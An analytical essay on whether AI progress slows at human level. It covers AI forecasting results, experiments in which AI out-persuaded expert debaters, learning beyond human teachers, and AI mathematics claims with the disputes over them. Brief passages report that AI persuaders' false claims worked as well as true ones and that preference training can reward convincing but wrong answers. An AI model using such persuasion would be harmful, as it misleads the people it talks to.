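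Betting profits are also hard to interpret. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. If every bet had been fair, the chance of multiplying the money this much would have been about 1 in 55,000. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for any one trader's success, but a more plausible one for the most successful of a great many traders. Scott Alexander suggests another explanation in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. A person might need hours to find one mispriced bet and work out the odds. A bot can do this for hundreds of markets every week, so it could make a fortune with ordinary skill on each question.

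These contests cover events at most a few months away. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that human judgement still has an edge when forecasting years ahead, but good AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this properly. Governments also want to know what would happen if they adopted a policy, which is harder to forecast. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional forecasts about a year ago, AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

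### Is there room above the best forecasters?

AI's rapid improvement at forecasting could stop just above the level of the best people or continue well beyond it. Alexander thinks this makes forecasting a great test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view. If AI levels off, they may also be right about persuasion and research, but if it doesn't, we should expect AI to surpass people by a wide margin in other skills too. He wrote in July 2026 that we would have a good idea within a year and a decisive answer after two.

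Daniel Reeves replied in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, a post in his newsletter AGI Friday, that AI will become only slightly superhuman at forecasting. He thinks most events people care about are roughly as hard to predict as next month's weather. His evidence is *Prediction Without Markets*, a study he co-wrote on American football, baseball and film takings, in which prediction markets did only slightly better than polls and very simple statistical models.

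Even so, Reeves thinks forecasting is an exception and that AI will eventually become wildly superhuman at most other things. He compares Narayanan and Kapoor to someone who argues that superintelligence won't matter much because AI can't outplay people at Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill. The comparison seems right if AI levels off at forecasting, since that would tell us something about how random world events are but almost nothing about the limits of engineering or mathematics. But if AI far surpasses the best human forecasters, Narayanan and Kapoor will have lost one of their two chosen examples.

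Reeves's study is weaker evidence than he suggests. When markets barely beat a simple model, both may be close to the limit, or both may be missing the same things. Alexander adds in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sport is a special case because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep matches close. The sports markets improved on guessing by only 0.04 Brier points, compared with 0.13 for the Metaculus professionals, so geopolitical questions must be more predictable than matches.

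Part of the larger gain takes no skill. The answer to about 67 per cent of the yes-or-no questions in Metaculus's spring tournament was no, so someone who answered 33 per cent every time would score 0.22, or 0.03 better than guessing. That leaves about 0.10 points for knowledge and judgement, more than double the whole gain in sport.

These figures also put the professionals' headroom between zero and 0.48. Always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25, so the professionals' improvement of 0.13 gives them an average score of 0.12. Their headroom is zero if none of that error can be removed, and 0.12 / 0.25, or 0.48, if a perfect forecaster could foresee everything. Alexander gives about a 70 per cent chance that AI will go far beyond the best people, but the scores alone are consistent with any headroom in this range.

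To narrow it down, he uses a rough scale on which the professionals score 35, the best AI 30 and a perfect forecaster 100. He then supposes that AI's final lead over people will match one of three past leads:

- Prediction markets' lead over simple models would take AI to 56.
- The lead of Samotsvety, an elite forecasting team, over ordinary superforecasters would take it to 65.
- Chess programs' lead over human champions, measured by how many pawns they can give away and still win, would take it to 85.

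Alexander estimates that, for events that a market puts at 50 per cent and that then happen, the AI would give an average probability of 54 per cent at the lowest of the three scores and 62 per cent at the highest. These gains are larger than they sound. A forecaster whose probabilities match how often things happen could average 54 per cent on the events that happen by sorting all the market's 50 per cent events into two equal groups, with true chances of 64 and 36 per cent. Averaging 62 per cent would take groups at about 75 and 25 per cent. Knowing which group a possible coup belonged to would help someone decide whether to evacuate an embassy.

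Alexander describes his calculations as napkin maths. Their more basic weakness is that none of the three comparisons measures how random world events are. Chess players can see the whole board, so a champion's distance from perfect play is no evidence of how far ahead anyone could foresee a coup.

Past forecasting results give some reason to distrust an apparent limit. According to the Hindustan Times, Barbara Mellers and others found in 2015 that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. As with the junior doctors reading x-rays, anyone who estimated the limit from regular forecasters alone would have set it too low, though the superforecasters could be near it themselves. If systems built in different ways, from different data, all stopped improving at the same score, that would be good evidence of irreducible error, especially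 if none of them could see the others' forecasts or a market price.

### Persuasion by text

Reeves tentatively accepts persuasion as a fairer test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Randomness is a less obvious reason to expect a low ceiling in persuasion, because a persuader can change the outcome while a forecaster has to wait for it. The best evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with a total of 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

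In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader, and then rated their agreement again. They did not know whether the persuader was a person or an AI model. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among participants who had chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics. The persuasive conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes.

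Hackenburg and colleagues recruited three groups of skilled persuaders. They held a four-round contest for 1,154 members of the public and invited roughly the best tenth to the study. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the proposals that everyone argued for and had about eight hours of paid time to research them. The third group was professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The best performers in each group could win up to £1,000.

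| Persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 | At least 0.64 |
| Best members of the public | 7.2 | 5.6 | At least 0.44 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 | At least 0.46 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 | At least 0.36 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 | At least 0.30 |

The best possible performance is unknown, so the headroom figures use AI's result instead, and they use the unrelated chat in place of chance. On this measure, even the debaters were well short of the limit. The researchers also estimated how persuasive each of the 275 people in the first two experiments was, and found nobody who could reliably match AI's average.

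In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them, studied its instructions, saw how much each of their own conversations had changed someone's mind, and could check what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54 per cent more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. The AI's lead over them, measured within each experiment, shrank from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after.

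The same experiment included a version of the AI that had to write about as slowly and briefly as the debaters. Its messages averaged 55 words and took about 92 seconds, compared with 294 words and under a second for the unrestricted version. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

The most likely explanation is the amount of information. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted version made about 12. The groups of people and versions of AI that made more claims also changed more minds. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied.

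This result counts against the view that speed rarely matters. A chat about policy doesn't require long calculations or fast reactions, but the other person has limited time. The debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words, so at their pace one typical AI message would have taken more than eight minutes. Speed could matter in the same way in teaching, sales, and other situations where someone has to explain a lot before a listener gives up.

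The tie also gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support. With the same time and about the same number of words, AI was no better than trained debaters at deciding what to say. The result may understate AI's skill, because the researchers told it to persuade people by giving information, a method that may suit long messages better. They also restricted speed and length together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

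The debaters may have been at a disadvantage too. The chat program disabled copying and pasting, to keep out AI-generated text, and didn't let persuaders type while they waited for a reply. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction allows people to use simple automated tools. A debater who could paste prepared paragraphs might have closed some of the gap, though finding the right paragraph for each reply would take time.

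### Acting against one's own interest

In the fourth experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to AI or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to AI gave 21.3 pence more.

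AI therefore raised more than three times as much extra money as the professional canvassers, whose headroom on this task was at least 14.7 / 21.3, or 0.69. However, the canvassers had to work by text, and their skills may depend on voice and presence. The people they messaged were also paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation, which street fundraisers can't count on.

The experiment also does not settle Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which concerns people acting against their own self-interest. Their essay had already criticised an earlier study in which AI tried to persuade people to donate a £20 bonus to charity, on the grounds that people often donate voluntarily. That objection is stronger when only £1 is at stake. The opinion experiments test the prediction even less directly, because moving a slider about government policy requires no sacrifice.

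Self-interest is hard to define. A person who sends money to a fraudster usually thinks it is a good investment, and acts against their own interest only in the sense that they would refuse if they knew the facts. This kind of persuasion depends on people not detecting false claims, which is worrying given how well false claims worked in the experiments. But people have more reason to check a claim when their savings are at risk, so success at changing opinions and decisions about small sums may not carry over.

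Time to reconsider may also protect people. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the opinion experiments. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and by then neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. But this fading would be little help to someone who had already transferred money to a fraudster.

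A direct test would have to risk something people want to keep. Researchers could give participants £50, let AI and experienced salespeople try to sell them a bet that loses on average, and refund any losses afterwards. If AI sold many more of these bets than salespeople who could speak to their customers and use prepared material, that would be strong evidence against the prediction about persuasion.

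## Does AI progress slow when it reaches human level?

Forecasting bots caught up with a team of professionals in 2026 but have not clearly passed it. We would see this if AI progress slowed at human level, but also if the bots were only a few months from a clear lead. There are three main reasons to expect a slowdown even in tasks where AI could do much better than people. Language models learn from text that people wrote, people have to judge whether the results are good, and the people who design AI may find it hard to build something more capable than themselves.

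### How a learner can beat its teachers

A model that learns to imitate people can do better than they do, provided that its teachers make different mistakes. Suppose the teachers answer yes-or-no questions, each of them right 60 per cent of the time and independently of the others. The majority answer among three teachers is right if all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), which adds up to 64.8 per cent. With 101 teachers, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time.

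Voting does not cancel errors that all the teachers share. If every teacher gives the same wrong answer to one question in five, and each is right 75 per cent of the time on the others, each scores 60 per cent overall (0.8 × 0.75). A majority vote of 101 teachers scores only 80 per cent, and adding a million more would not raise it. Voting can also lower accuracy. On questions where each teacher is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority of 101 is wrong about 98 per cent of the time.

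In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested the idea with chess. They trained small language models to predict the next character in written records of human games from the website Lichess. The models never saw a board, the rules or the players' ratings. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. Each played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at reduced strength. The first two models both reached a rating of about 1500. A player at that level would expect to score about 0.95 points a game against someone rated 1000. The third model did no better than the best players it had learned from.

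The improvement depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how a model chooses among possible moves. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move, including blunders, about as often as it predicts people would. Near zero, it almost always plays the most likely move, which works like a vote among the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified version of the problem, a learner at a temperature of 1 can never beat its best teacher, because its average result equals the average of its teachers' results.

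They also proved that a learner can combine the knowledge of different specialists. For example, two teachers might each know a different half of a subject and guess among four options on the other half, so that each scores 62.5 per cent. On every question, one teacher is certain of the right answer and the other has a one in four chance of picking it. The right answer gets 62.5 per cent of the combined probability and each wrong answer gets 12.5 per cent, so a learner that always picks the most likely answer scores 100 per cent. Something similar could help models that learn from the internet, where specialists in thousands of subjects have written about what they know.

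The chess results also seem to depend on variety in the teachers' choices. In common positions, the games of players rated up to 1500 showed less variety than those of the weaker groups. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is roughly a 1500-rated player who often makes mistakes, but that the same relationship doesn't hold between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. This explanation is plausible, but three models are too few to confirm it.

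The result shows how a model can remove errors that some of its teachers avoid, but the researchers say it is not evidence that a model could find solutions beyond any human expert. A model trained on the games of weak players may reach the level of a decent amateur this way, but this does not explain how a machine could play better than Magnus Carlsen.

### Why predicting text can be harder than writing it

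Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, gives one reason why human text might teach a model to do more than its writers can. A language model has to predict what people wrote, which can take more ability than writing it did (*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, 2023). Someone can write "8051 = 83 × 97" by choosing two prime numbers and multiplying them. A model that has read only "8051 =" has to find the factors, which is much harder when the numbers are large. Scientists write the results section of a paper after they have run the experiment, but a model that predicted it perfectly would have to foresee what they found.

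A model that already predicts text as well as people do can still reduce its errors by becoming more capable, so training on human text continues to reward improvement beyond the human level.

Among several objections in the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one reader disputed Yudkowsky's further claim that the training task is harder than being a human. The reader argued that brains also predict what they are about to see and hear, and that predicting this perfectly would be just as hard. Yudkowsky replied that he only meant to rebut the idea that a system trained to imitate human text cannot exceed the abilities of the people who wrote it.

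Another reader saw no reason to think that models of realistic size, trained on a realistic amount of data, could ever predict that well. This objection is more serious, because training can reward a skill that no model ever attains, just as a school could offer a prize for a two-minute mile that no pupil would ever win. Yudkowsky's argument removes one reason to expect a ceiling at human level, but it doesn't show how far beyond that level models will get.

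Even a model with a superhuman ability to predict text may not use it to give better answers. If it is continuing an essay by a weak student, the best prediction includes the student's mistakes. Yudkowsky compares this to an actress who plays an error-prone character without being error-prone herself. To get the model's best answers, developers need another kind of training, which usually means scoring what it produces.

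### Learning from checked results

When a computer can score a system's attempts, the system can learn from them and may need no human examples. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way in 2017, starting with random moves and playing only against itself. For comparison, its developers trained another version on the games of human experts. That version was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught version was beating it within 24 hours of training. Self-play can also leave weaknesses, as the attacks on KataGo showed.

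David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, want to extend this kind of learning to the rest of AI. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that learning from human data is reaching its limits because developers have already used most of the best data, and because it doesn't contain theorems and technologies that people haven't discovered yet. They expect future systems to learn mainly from the measured effects of their own actions, such as changes in a user's heart rate or exam results. Their optimism is unsurprising, since both have spent much of their careers on learning by trial and error, but AlphaGo Zero is strong evidence that it works when success can be measured reliably.

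The method can start from a very low success rate. If a model solves a problem in 1 per cent of its attempts, it has a 99.3 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 500 attempts (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). When a computer can pick out the correct solution, developers can train the model on it without knowing the answer in advance. The model then succeeds more often on similar problems and can move on to harder ones. But if the model always fails at a problem, it gets no correct solutions to learn from.

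The checker also has to be very accurate. In 10,000 attempts, the same model would produce about 100 right answers and 9,900 wrong ones. A checker that accepts every right answer and only 5 per cent of the wrong ones would let through 495 wrong answers. Only 17 per cent of the accepted answers would be right, so the model would learn mostly from convincing mistakes.

### Mathematics as a test

Mathematics has some of the hardest problems people work on and some of the most reliable ways to check an answer. If learning from human text held AI near the human level, progress in mathematics should slow as models approach the ability of professional mathematicians.

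Test scores show little sign of a slowdown at human level. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. The best AI system scored about 5 per cent when the set appeared in July 2025. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version with 43 problems, and had then solved the only problem left that no AI had solved. But somebody already knew the answer to each problem, so the scores don't show whether AI can go beyond what mathematicians know.

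Open problems are a better test of that, as long as they really are open. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found solutions that were already published. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems, said "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

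Seven months later, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a well-known conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the disproof has already led to further work. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google have also announced advances in mathematics, so the progress does not seem to depend on one company's methods.

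On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model and announced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They fall into 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. If each group settles one problem, about 9 per cent of the problems led to a published result. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

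About 42 per cent of the main results have a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports a company representative's estimate that about half of the results were published without full verification.

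OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. These seventeen are 2.4 per cent of the total, but the true share with errors is probably higher, since few people had read the rest. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) adds that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some of the proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would make its success rate much easier to judge.

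### What a computer check leaves to people

A Lean proof is very strong evidence that a statement is true, but people still have to check that it is the statement they intended. Someone might ask for three whole numbers a, b and c such that a³ + b³ = c³ and forget to exclude zero. A model could answer 0, 1 and 1, and Lean would accept that answer, although mathematicians have proved that no positive whole numbers work.

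OpenAI's most famous results have raised similar questions. In September 2026 the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. The prize for solving it is $1 million. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model found the solution in about 88 hours, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17.

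A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean proof did not match the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that two mathematicians who had been working on the problem allege that the company had access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. If the allegation were true, the result would be weaker evidence that the model had gone beyond the people it learned from.

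On 26 October OpenAI claimed three more results. Two were a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in geometry and a disproof of an assumption about how quickly computers can solve certain problems. OpenAI released the model's output for these two so that experts could begin to study them. The third was a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematical basis of particle physics, exists. OpenAI described this result as part of another million-dollar problem.

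After the release of the Lean code, Peter Woit, who writes about mathematics and physics, objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026) that the model had proved only a weak kind of existence, which the official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes. He adds in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the published assessments mainly check whether the Lean code agrees with the claims in words. His objection can hold even if a computer verified every step correctly, because readers may have misunderstood what the model had proved.

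All this makes it hard to say exactly how far AI has come in mathematics. But a model that writes a Lean proof settling an open question as mathematicians intended it has gone beyond its training text at least on that question, because no mathematician had written such a proof. So far, the need for human judges has slowed the acceptance of AI's results more than their production. If one mathematician spent two weeks reviewing each of the 722 manuscripts, the job would take nearly 28 years. A senior mathematician quoted by Information Age found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it in the bin.

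### Fields where answers are hard to check

Most fields have no automatic checker like Lean. To improve a model's legal advice or essays, developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer, then train the model to produce more answers like the preferred one. The judges don't need to be able to write answers that good, just as an audience can recognise a better pianist without being able to play. Ordinary people could therefore train a model to write better than any of them can.

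This stops working when the judges can no longer tell which answer is better. A large panel can make up for judges who are right only 60 per cent of the time, as with the teachers, but not for judges who do no better than chance. If wrong answers sound more convincing than right ones, training will make the model more convincing and less accurate. This is a danger because Hackenburg and colleagues found in their experiments that false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

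The case for a slowdown is therefore strongest in such fields. The slowdown would begin where people can no longer judge the answers, which may be well above the level at which they can produce them. Developers can raise that limit by splitting an answer into parts that are easier to check, or by having another model point out possible errors for a person to confirm. They can also wait for the outcome, but a ten-year business strategy provides only one result per decade. Models that get better at mathematical reasoning may also give better legal advice, though it is unclear how much of the improvement carries over.

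People also have to write and mark the tests that measure progress. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) argues that a question best distinguishes two systems when its difficulty is close to their ability. As AI improves, the easy questions become useless for comparing systems, and only a few experts can write harder ones. Suppose a test has 90 easy questions and 10 very hard ones, and two systems solve all the easy ones. If one system also solves two of the hard questions and the other solves all ten, they score 92 and 100. The second system is far better at hard problems, but its score is only 8 points higher.

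This can make AI appear to have slowed near human level when the test has only run out of harder questions. Esposito and Zhang also conclude that good new questions will cost more and more to produce, but this is an assumption of their economic model rather than a result derived from it. Finding new questions is less of a problem where answers are easy to check. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large primes and ask for the factors, and mathematicians have many unsolved problems.

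### Can designers build past their own level?

Some people expect AI to slow down near human level because humans design it. On this view, AI built by Martians would get stuck near the Martian level. Unlike most arguments for a progress ceiling, this one explains why the limit would be close to human ability.

Designers can build a machine that is better than they are at a task. Chess programs surpassed their programmers long before they reached Kasparov's level. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, though the people who built it could not have. Its designers created a way of learning and a way of scoring the results, and the program found the good moves itself.

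A better version of the argument is that finding new ways for machines to learn takes insight, and the remaining discoveries might be too hard for people. This is possible, but the difficulty of the next discovery has no obvious connection with whether AI has just matched people at law or medicine. Research could get stuck well before AI reaches human level or long after. Thousands of researchers also share ideas and use computers, so together they can design more than one person could. And if AI takes over some of the research, as Good expected, the designers will become more capable as the systems they design do.

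### How wide is the human range?

AI might also spend a long time near human level because the distance from the weakest people to the strongest is large. Yudkowsky thinks this distance is small. He imagines a line that runs from a mouse through a chimpanzee to a village idiot and then Einstein, with the last two almost touching. On this view, human brains are so similar that an AI system that had just passed the village idiot could pass Einstein very soon afterwards.

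Katja Grace disputes the inference in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015). Grace imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look the same, although some do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. A slow one may only have a broken fuel tank, which someone could fix in an afternoon. But a person whose home-made car has just matched the slow one's speed could not turn it into a rocket car in an afternoon. Likewise, less able people may have the same basic design as Einstein with more things wrong with it, such as harmful mutations. We could then infer little from the similarity of their brains about how hard it is to design a better mind.

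AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* gives evidence that human ability varies a great deal. A 1957 study of scientific laboratories found that the most productive researchers often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. At most tasks, some people do no better than chance. But AI Impacts warns that such differences may come from training or other skills rather than general cognitive ability.

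Scott Alexander had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing until he saw Grace's data. In Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, he looks for a way to reconcile them and considers several explanations besides mutations:

- Brains may be poorly suited to tasks like chess. Alexander compares this to a child with a powerful computer that is locked so that it runs only the game Minecraft. She can build a calculator out of blocks in the game, but it will be extremely slow. People might differ mainly in how much of their brain's power they can apply to chess. Alexander objects that driving should suit our brains well, yet self-driving cars also seemed stuck for a while between the worst human drivers and the best.
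- AI may be far above people in some parts of a task and far below them in others, so that its overall performance falls within the human range. Alexander accepts that this happens but finds it surprising that the average should land there so often.
- The human range may really be enormous. If a mouse scored 10 on some scale of intelligence, a chimpanzee 20 and Einstein 200, there would be room for a village idiot at 50 and an average person at 100.

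Alexander cites brain size as rough evidence for the last of these. In a sample of 46 men, brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, while chimpanzee brains range from about 275 to 500. The largest and smallest human brains in the sample differ by 450 cubic centimetres, and the smallest is at least 550 larger than a chimpanzee's, though Alexander calls the two gaps about equal. Brain size is also a weak guide to intelligence.

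Uneven abilities seem the most useful explanation for present AI, because its scores differ so much from one ability to another. They also make the average less surprising than Alexander thinks. People compare AI with humans only on tasks where it is no longer hopeless but not yet far ahead in every part.

Yudkowsky and Grace may also be talking about different distances. Two brains can be almost identical in design and still perform very differently, as the rocket cars do. Predicting AI progress requires knowing how much work it takes to get from one level of performance to the other. The best evidence about that comes from systems that have already crossed the human range.

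### How long the crossing took

The figures for board games and Jeopardy! come from AI Impacts.

| Task | Starting level | Level reached | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Amateur (rating of 1300) | World champion (2800) | About 40 years |
| Checkers | Respectable amateur, 1952 | Beat the second-highest-rated player ever, 1994 | About 40 years |
| Go | Low amateur | Most of the way to the best professionals | About 25 years |
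| Jeopardy! (quiz) | Weaker champions | Above the best champions, 2011 | 2 to 3 years |
| Image recognition | Less practised person (12 per cent errors) | More practised person (5 per cent errors) | About 2 years |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Well below specialists (39 per cent correct) | Above the average specialist (70 per cent) | About 1.5 years |

These times cover very different parts of the human range. The Jeopardy! figure starts at champion level, and AI Impacts guesses that crossing the full range would have taken at least a decade. For image recognition, Olga Russakovsky and others reported in 2015 how well two people could sort photographs into a thousand categories, including many breeds of dog. The best programs passed the weaker of the two in 2013 and the stronger in early 2015. Both people had practised the task, and the gap between them is a tiny part of the human range, so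 crossing the full range must have taken longer. On the science questions, GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored about 39 per cent, and OpenAI's o1 reached about 78 per cent in September 2024. o1's score is above the average specialist's but perhaps not the best specialist's.

Even so, recent systems have probably crossed the range of human ability faster than chess programs did. Chess programmers had to wait decades for faster computers, while developers now spend far more money and can start from a model that has already learned a great deal about many subjects. Chess programs spent forty years at the level of ordinary players, but they were so different from recent systems that this is a poor guide to how long AI will spend at the level of ordinary lawyers.

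The crossing times alone don't show whether progress slows at the top. Chess programs gained about 38 rating points a year as they rose from 1300 to 2800. Since 1997, they have gained about 28 points a year, rising from roughly 2800 to around 3600. This could be a mild slowdown, but their ratings are uncertain by a couple of hundred points, and there may be less left to gain as play nears perfection.

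In Go, by contrast, progress sped up after programs reached human level. Programs took about 25 years to cover most of the human range. Then, in little more than a year and a half, AlphaGo Zero gained at least 600 rating points over the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. Its developers had found a better way for it to learn, and passing the best human player had not made such improvements any harder to find.

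## What can people still do better than AI, and why?

AI has yet to match ordinary adults at some everyday jobs, such as loading a dishwasher, even though Go programs kept improving after they passed the best human player. Engineers have been listing human strengths since at least 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control. To work out which jobs to give to machines, Fitts and his co-authors listed five things that machines did better, including repetitive tasks and calculation, and six that people did better.

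| What people did better in 1951 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Fallen: instruments register single photons far more reliably than people do |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Fallen for naming what is in a photograph, less clear for fine spatial detail |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Fallen in small unfamiliar games, still stands in much physical and open-ended work |
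| Storing a lot of information for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Fallen for storage, still stands for lasting learning on the job |
| Reasoning from examples to a general rule | Fallen for short puzzles |
| Exercising judgement | Probably still stands in open-ended work, though few tests measure it |

*Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (De Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints the list and defends it as a rough description of how designers work: they automate a job when a machine does it better. Fitts and his co-authors compared people only with "present-day machines" and warned that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future", though some critics reject their approach because it suggests that people and computers have fixed strengths. The list has held up well as a description of people and machines in 1951. But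 it leaves out jobs that both do well and jobs that neither can do, an omission that is also central to a later dispute.

### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests fairly easily, but that making them see and move as well as a one-year-old was hard and perhaps impossible. The popular version of Moravec's paradox is that whatever is hard for people is easy for AI, and vice versa.

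Moravec explained this by evolution. Our ancestors had been sensing and moving for up to a billion years, so large parts of the brain are highly refined for both. He thought abstract reasoning was perhaps less than 100,000 years old and that we are still bad at it. On this account, chess seems harder than walking because our brains are poorly equipped for it, while they handle walking so well that we don't notice the work.

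Epoch AI's *Moravec's paradox* argues that evolution will have refined a skill most if the skill is very old and being better at it greatly helped animals survive and reproduce. Perception and movement meet both conditions. Epoch AI admits that the argument assumes there was always room for a better design, since extra time would achieve nothing if evolution had found the best one early. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* similarly predicts that AI will take longest to catch up at the tasks that suit people best.

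In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (January 2026), Narayanan argues that the paradox is neither true nor useful. He says that nobody has ever tested it, and that it seems true only because AI researchers take little interest in tasks that are easy for both people and AI, such as judging how bright a picture is, or hard for both, such as predicting hit songs.

Suppose 400 tasks fall evenly into four groups: easy for both people and AI, hard for both, easy only for people, and easy only for AI. Knowing that a task is easy for people then doesn't help predict whether it is easy for AI. But if researchers ignore the first two groups, the remaining 200 tasks fit Moravec's paradox perfectly. An online essay, *Moravec's Paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, makes much the same argument and gives geopolitical forecasting as an example of a task that is hard for both. Bots have since matched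 professional forecasters, so tasks can also move between groups.

Narayanan doubts the evolutionary explanation too. Moravec was thinking of programs like STRIPS, which worked out how to stack blocks. These programs reasoned well in tiny worlds with fixed rules but failed elsewhere, because real problems require common sense. Believers in Moravec's paradox count common sense among the things that are hard for machines. Narayanan suspects that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine can acquire without the rest.

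Narayanan's best evidence that Moravec's paradox cannot predict progress is computer vision, which people used to cite in support of the paradox. Around 2012, programs suddenly became much better at recognising objects. Researchers had worked out most of the necessary ideas by the 1980s, before Moravec's book appeared, but didn't yet have the graphics chips to make them work. Narayanan warns that robotics could have a similar breakthrough, so people who rely on the paradox may worry too much about AI that can reason and not enough about robots.

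The argument about selection convincingly shows that the paradox is not a general law. Evolution may still explain why people are so good at seeing and moving, and therefore why AI has had so far to go. But we can't predict from this how long AI will need, because that depends on what machines lack and how easily someone can supply it. For vision, machines lacked computing power, which engineers knew how to increase.

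Narayanan also thinks we can manage without such predictions, because new technology spreads slowly. Factories took about 40 years to replace steam power with electricity. AI's effect on jobs may also spread slowly, but its abilities can arrive with very little warning, as happened on a test of learning in 2026.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

For several years, some of the clearest evidence of a human lead came from puzzles the solver had never seen before. In François Chollet's ARC-AGI tests, the solver sees a few examples of coloured grids before and after a change, and must work out the rule behind it. Chollet's team checked that people could solve every puzzle in the second version, but *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the best AI systems scored 3.0 per cent in May 2025. By December 2026, the winner of an annual contest had scored 91.25 per cent on another hidden set of these puzzles,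 according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the technology site Paktechstan.

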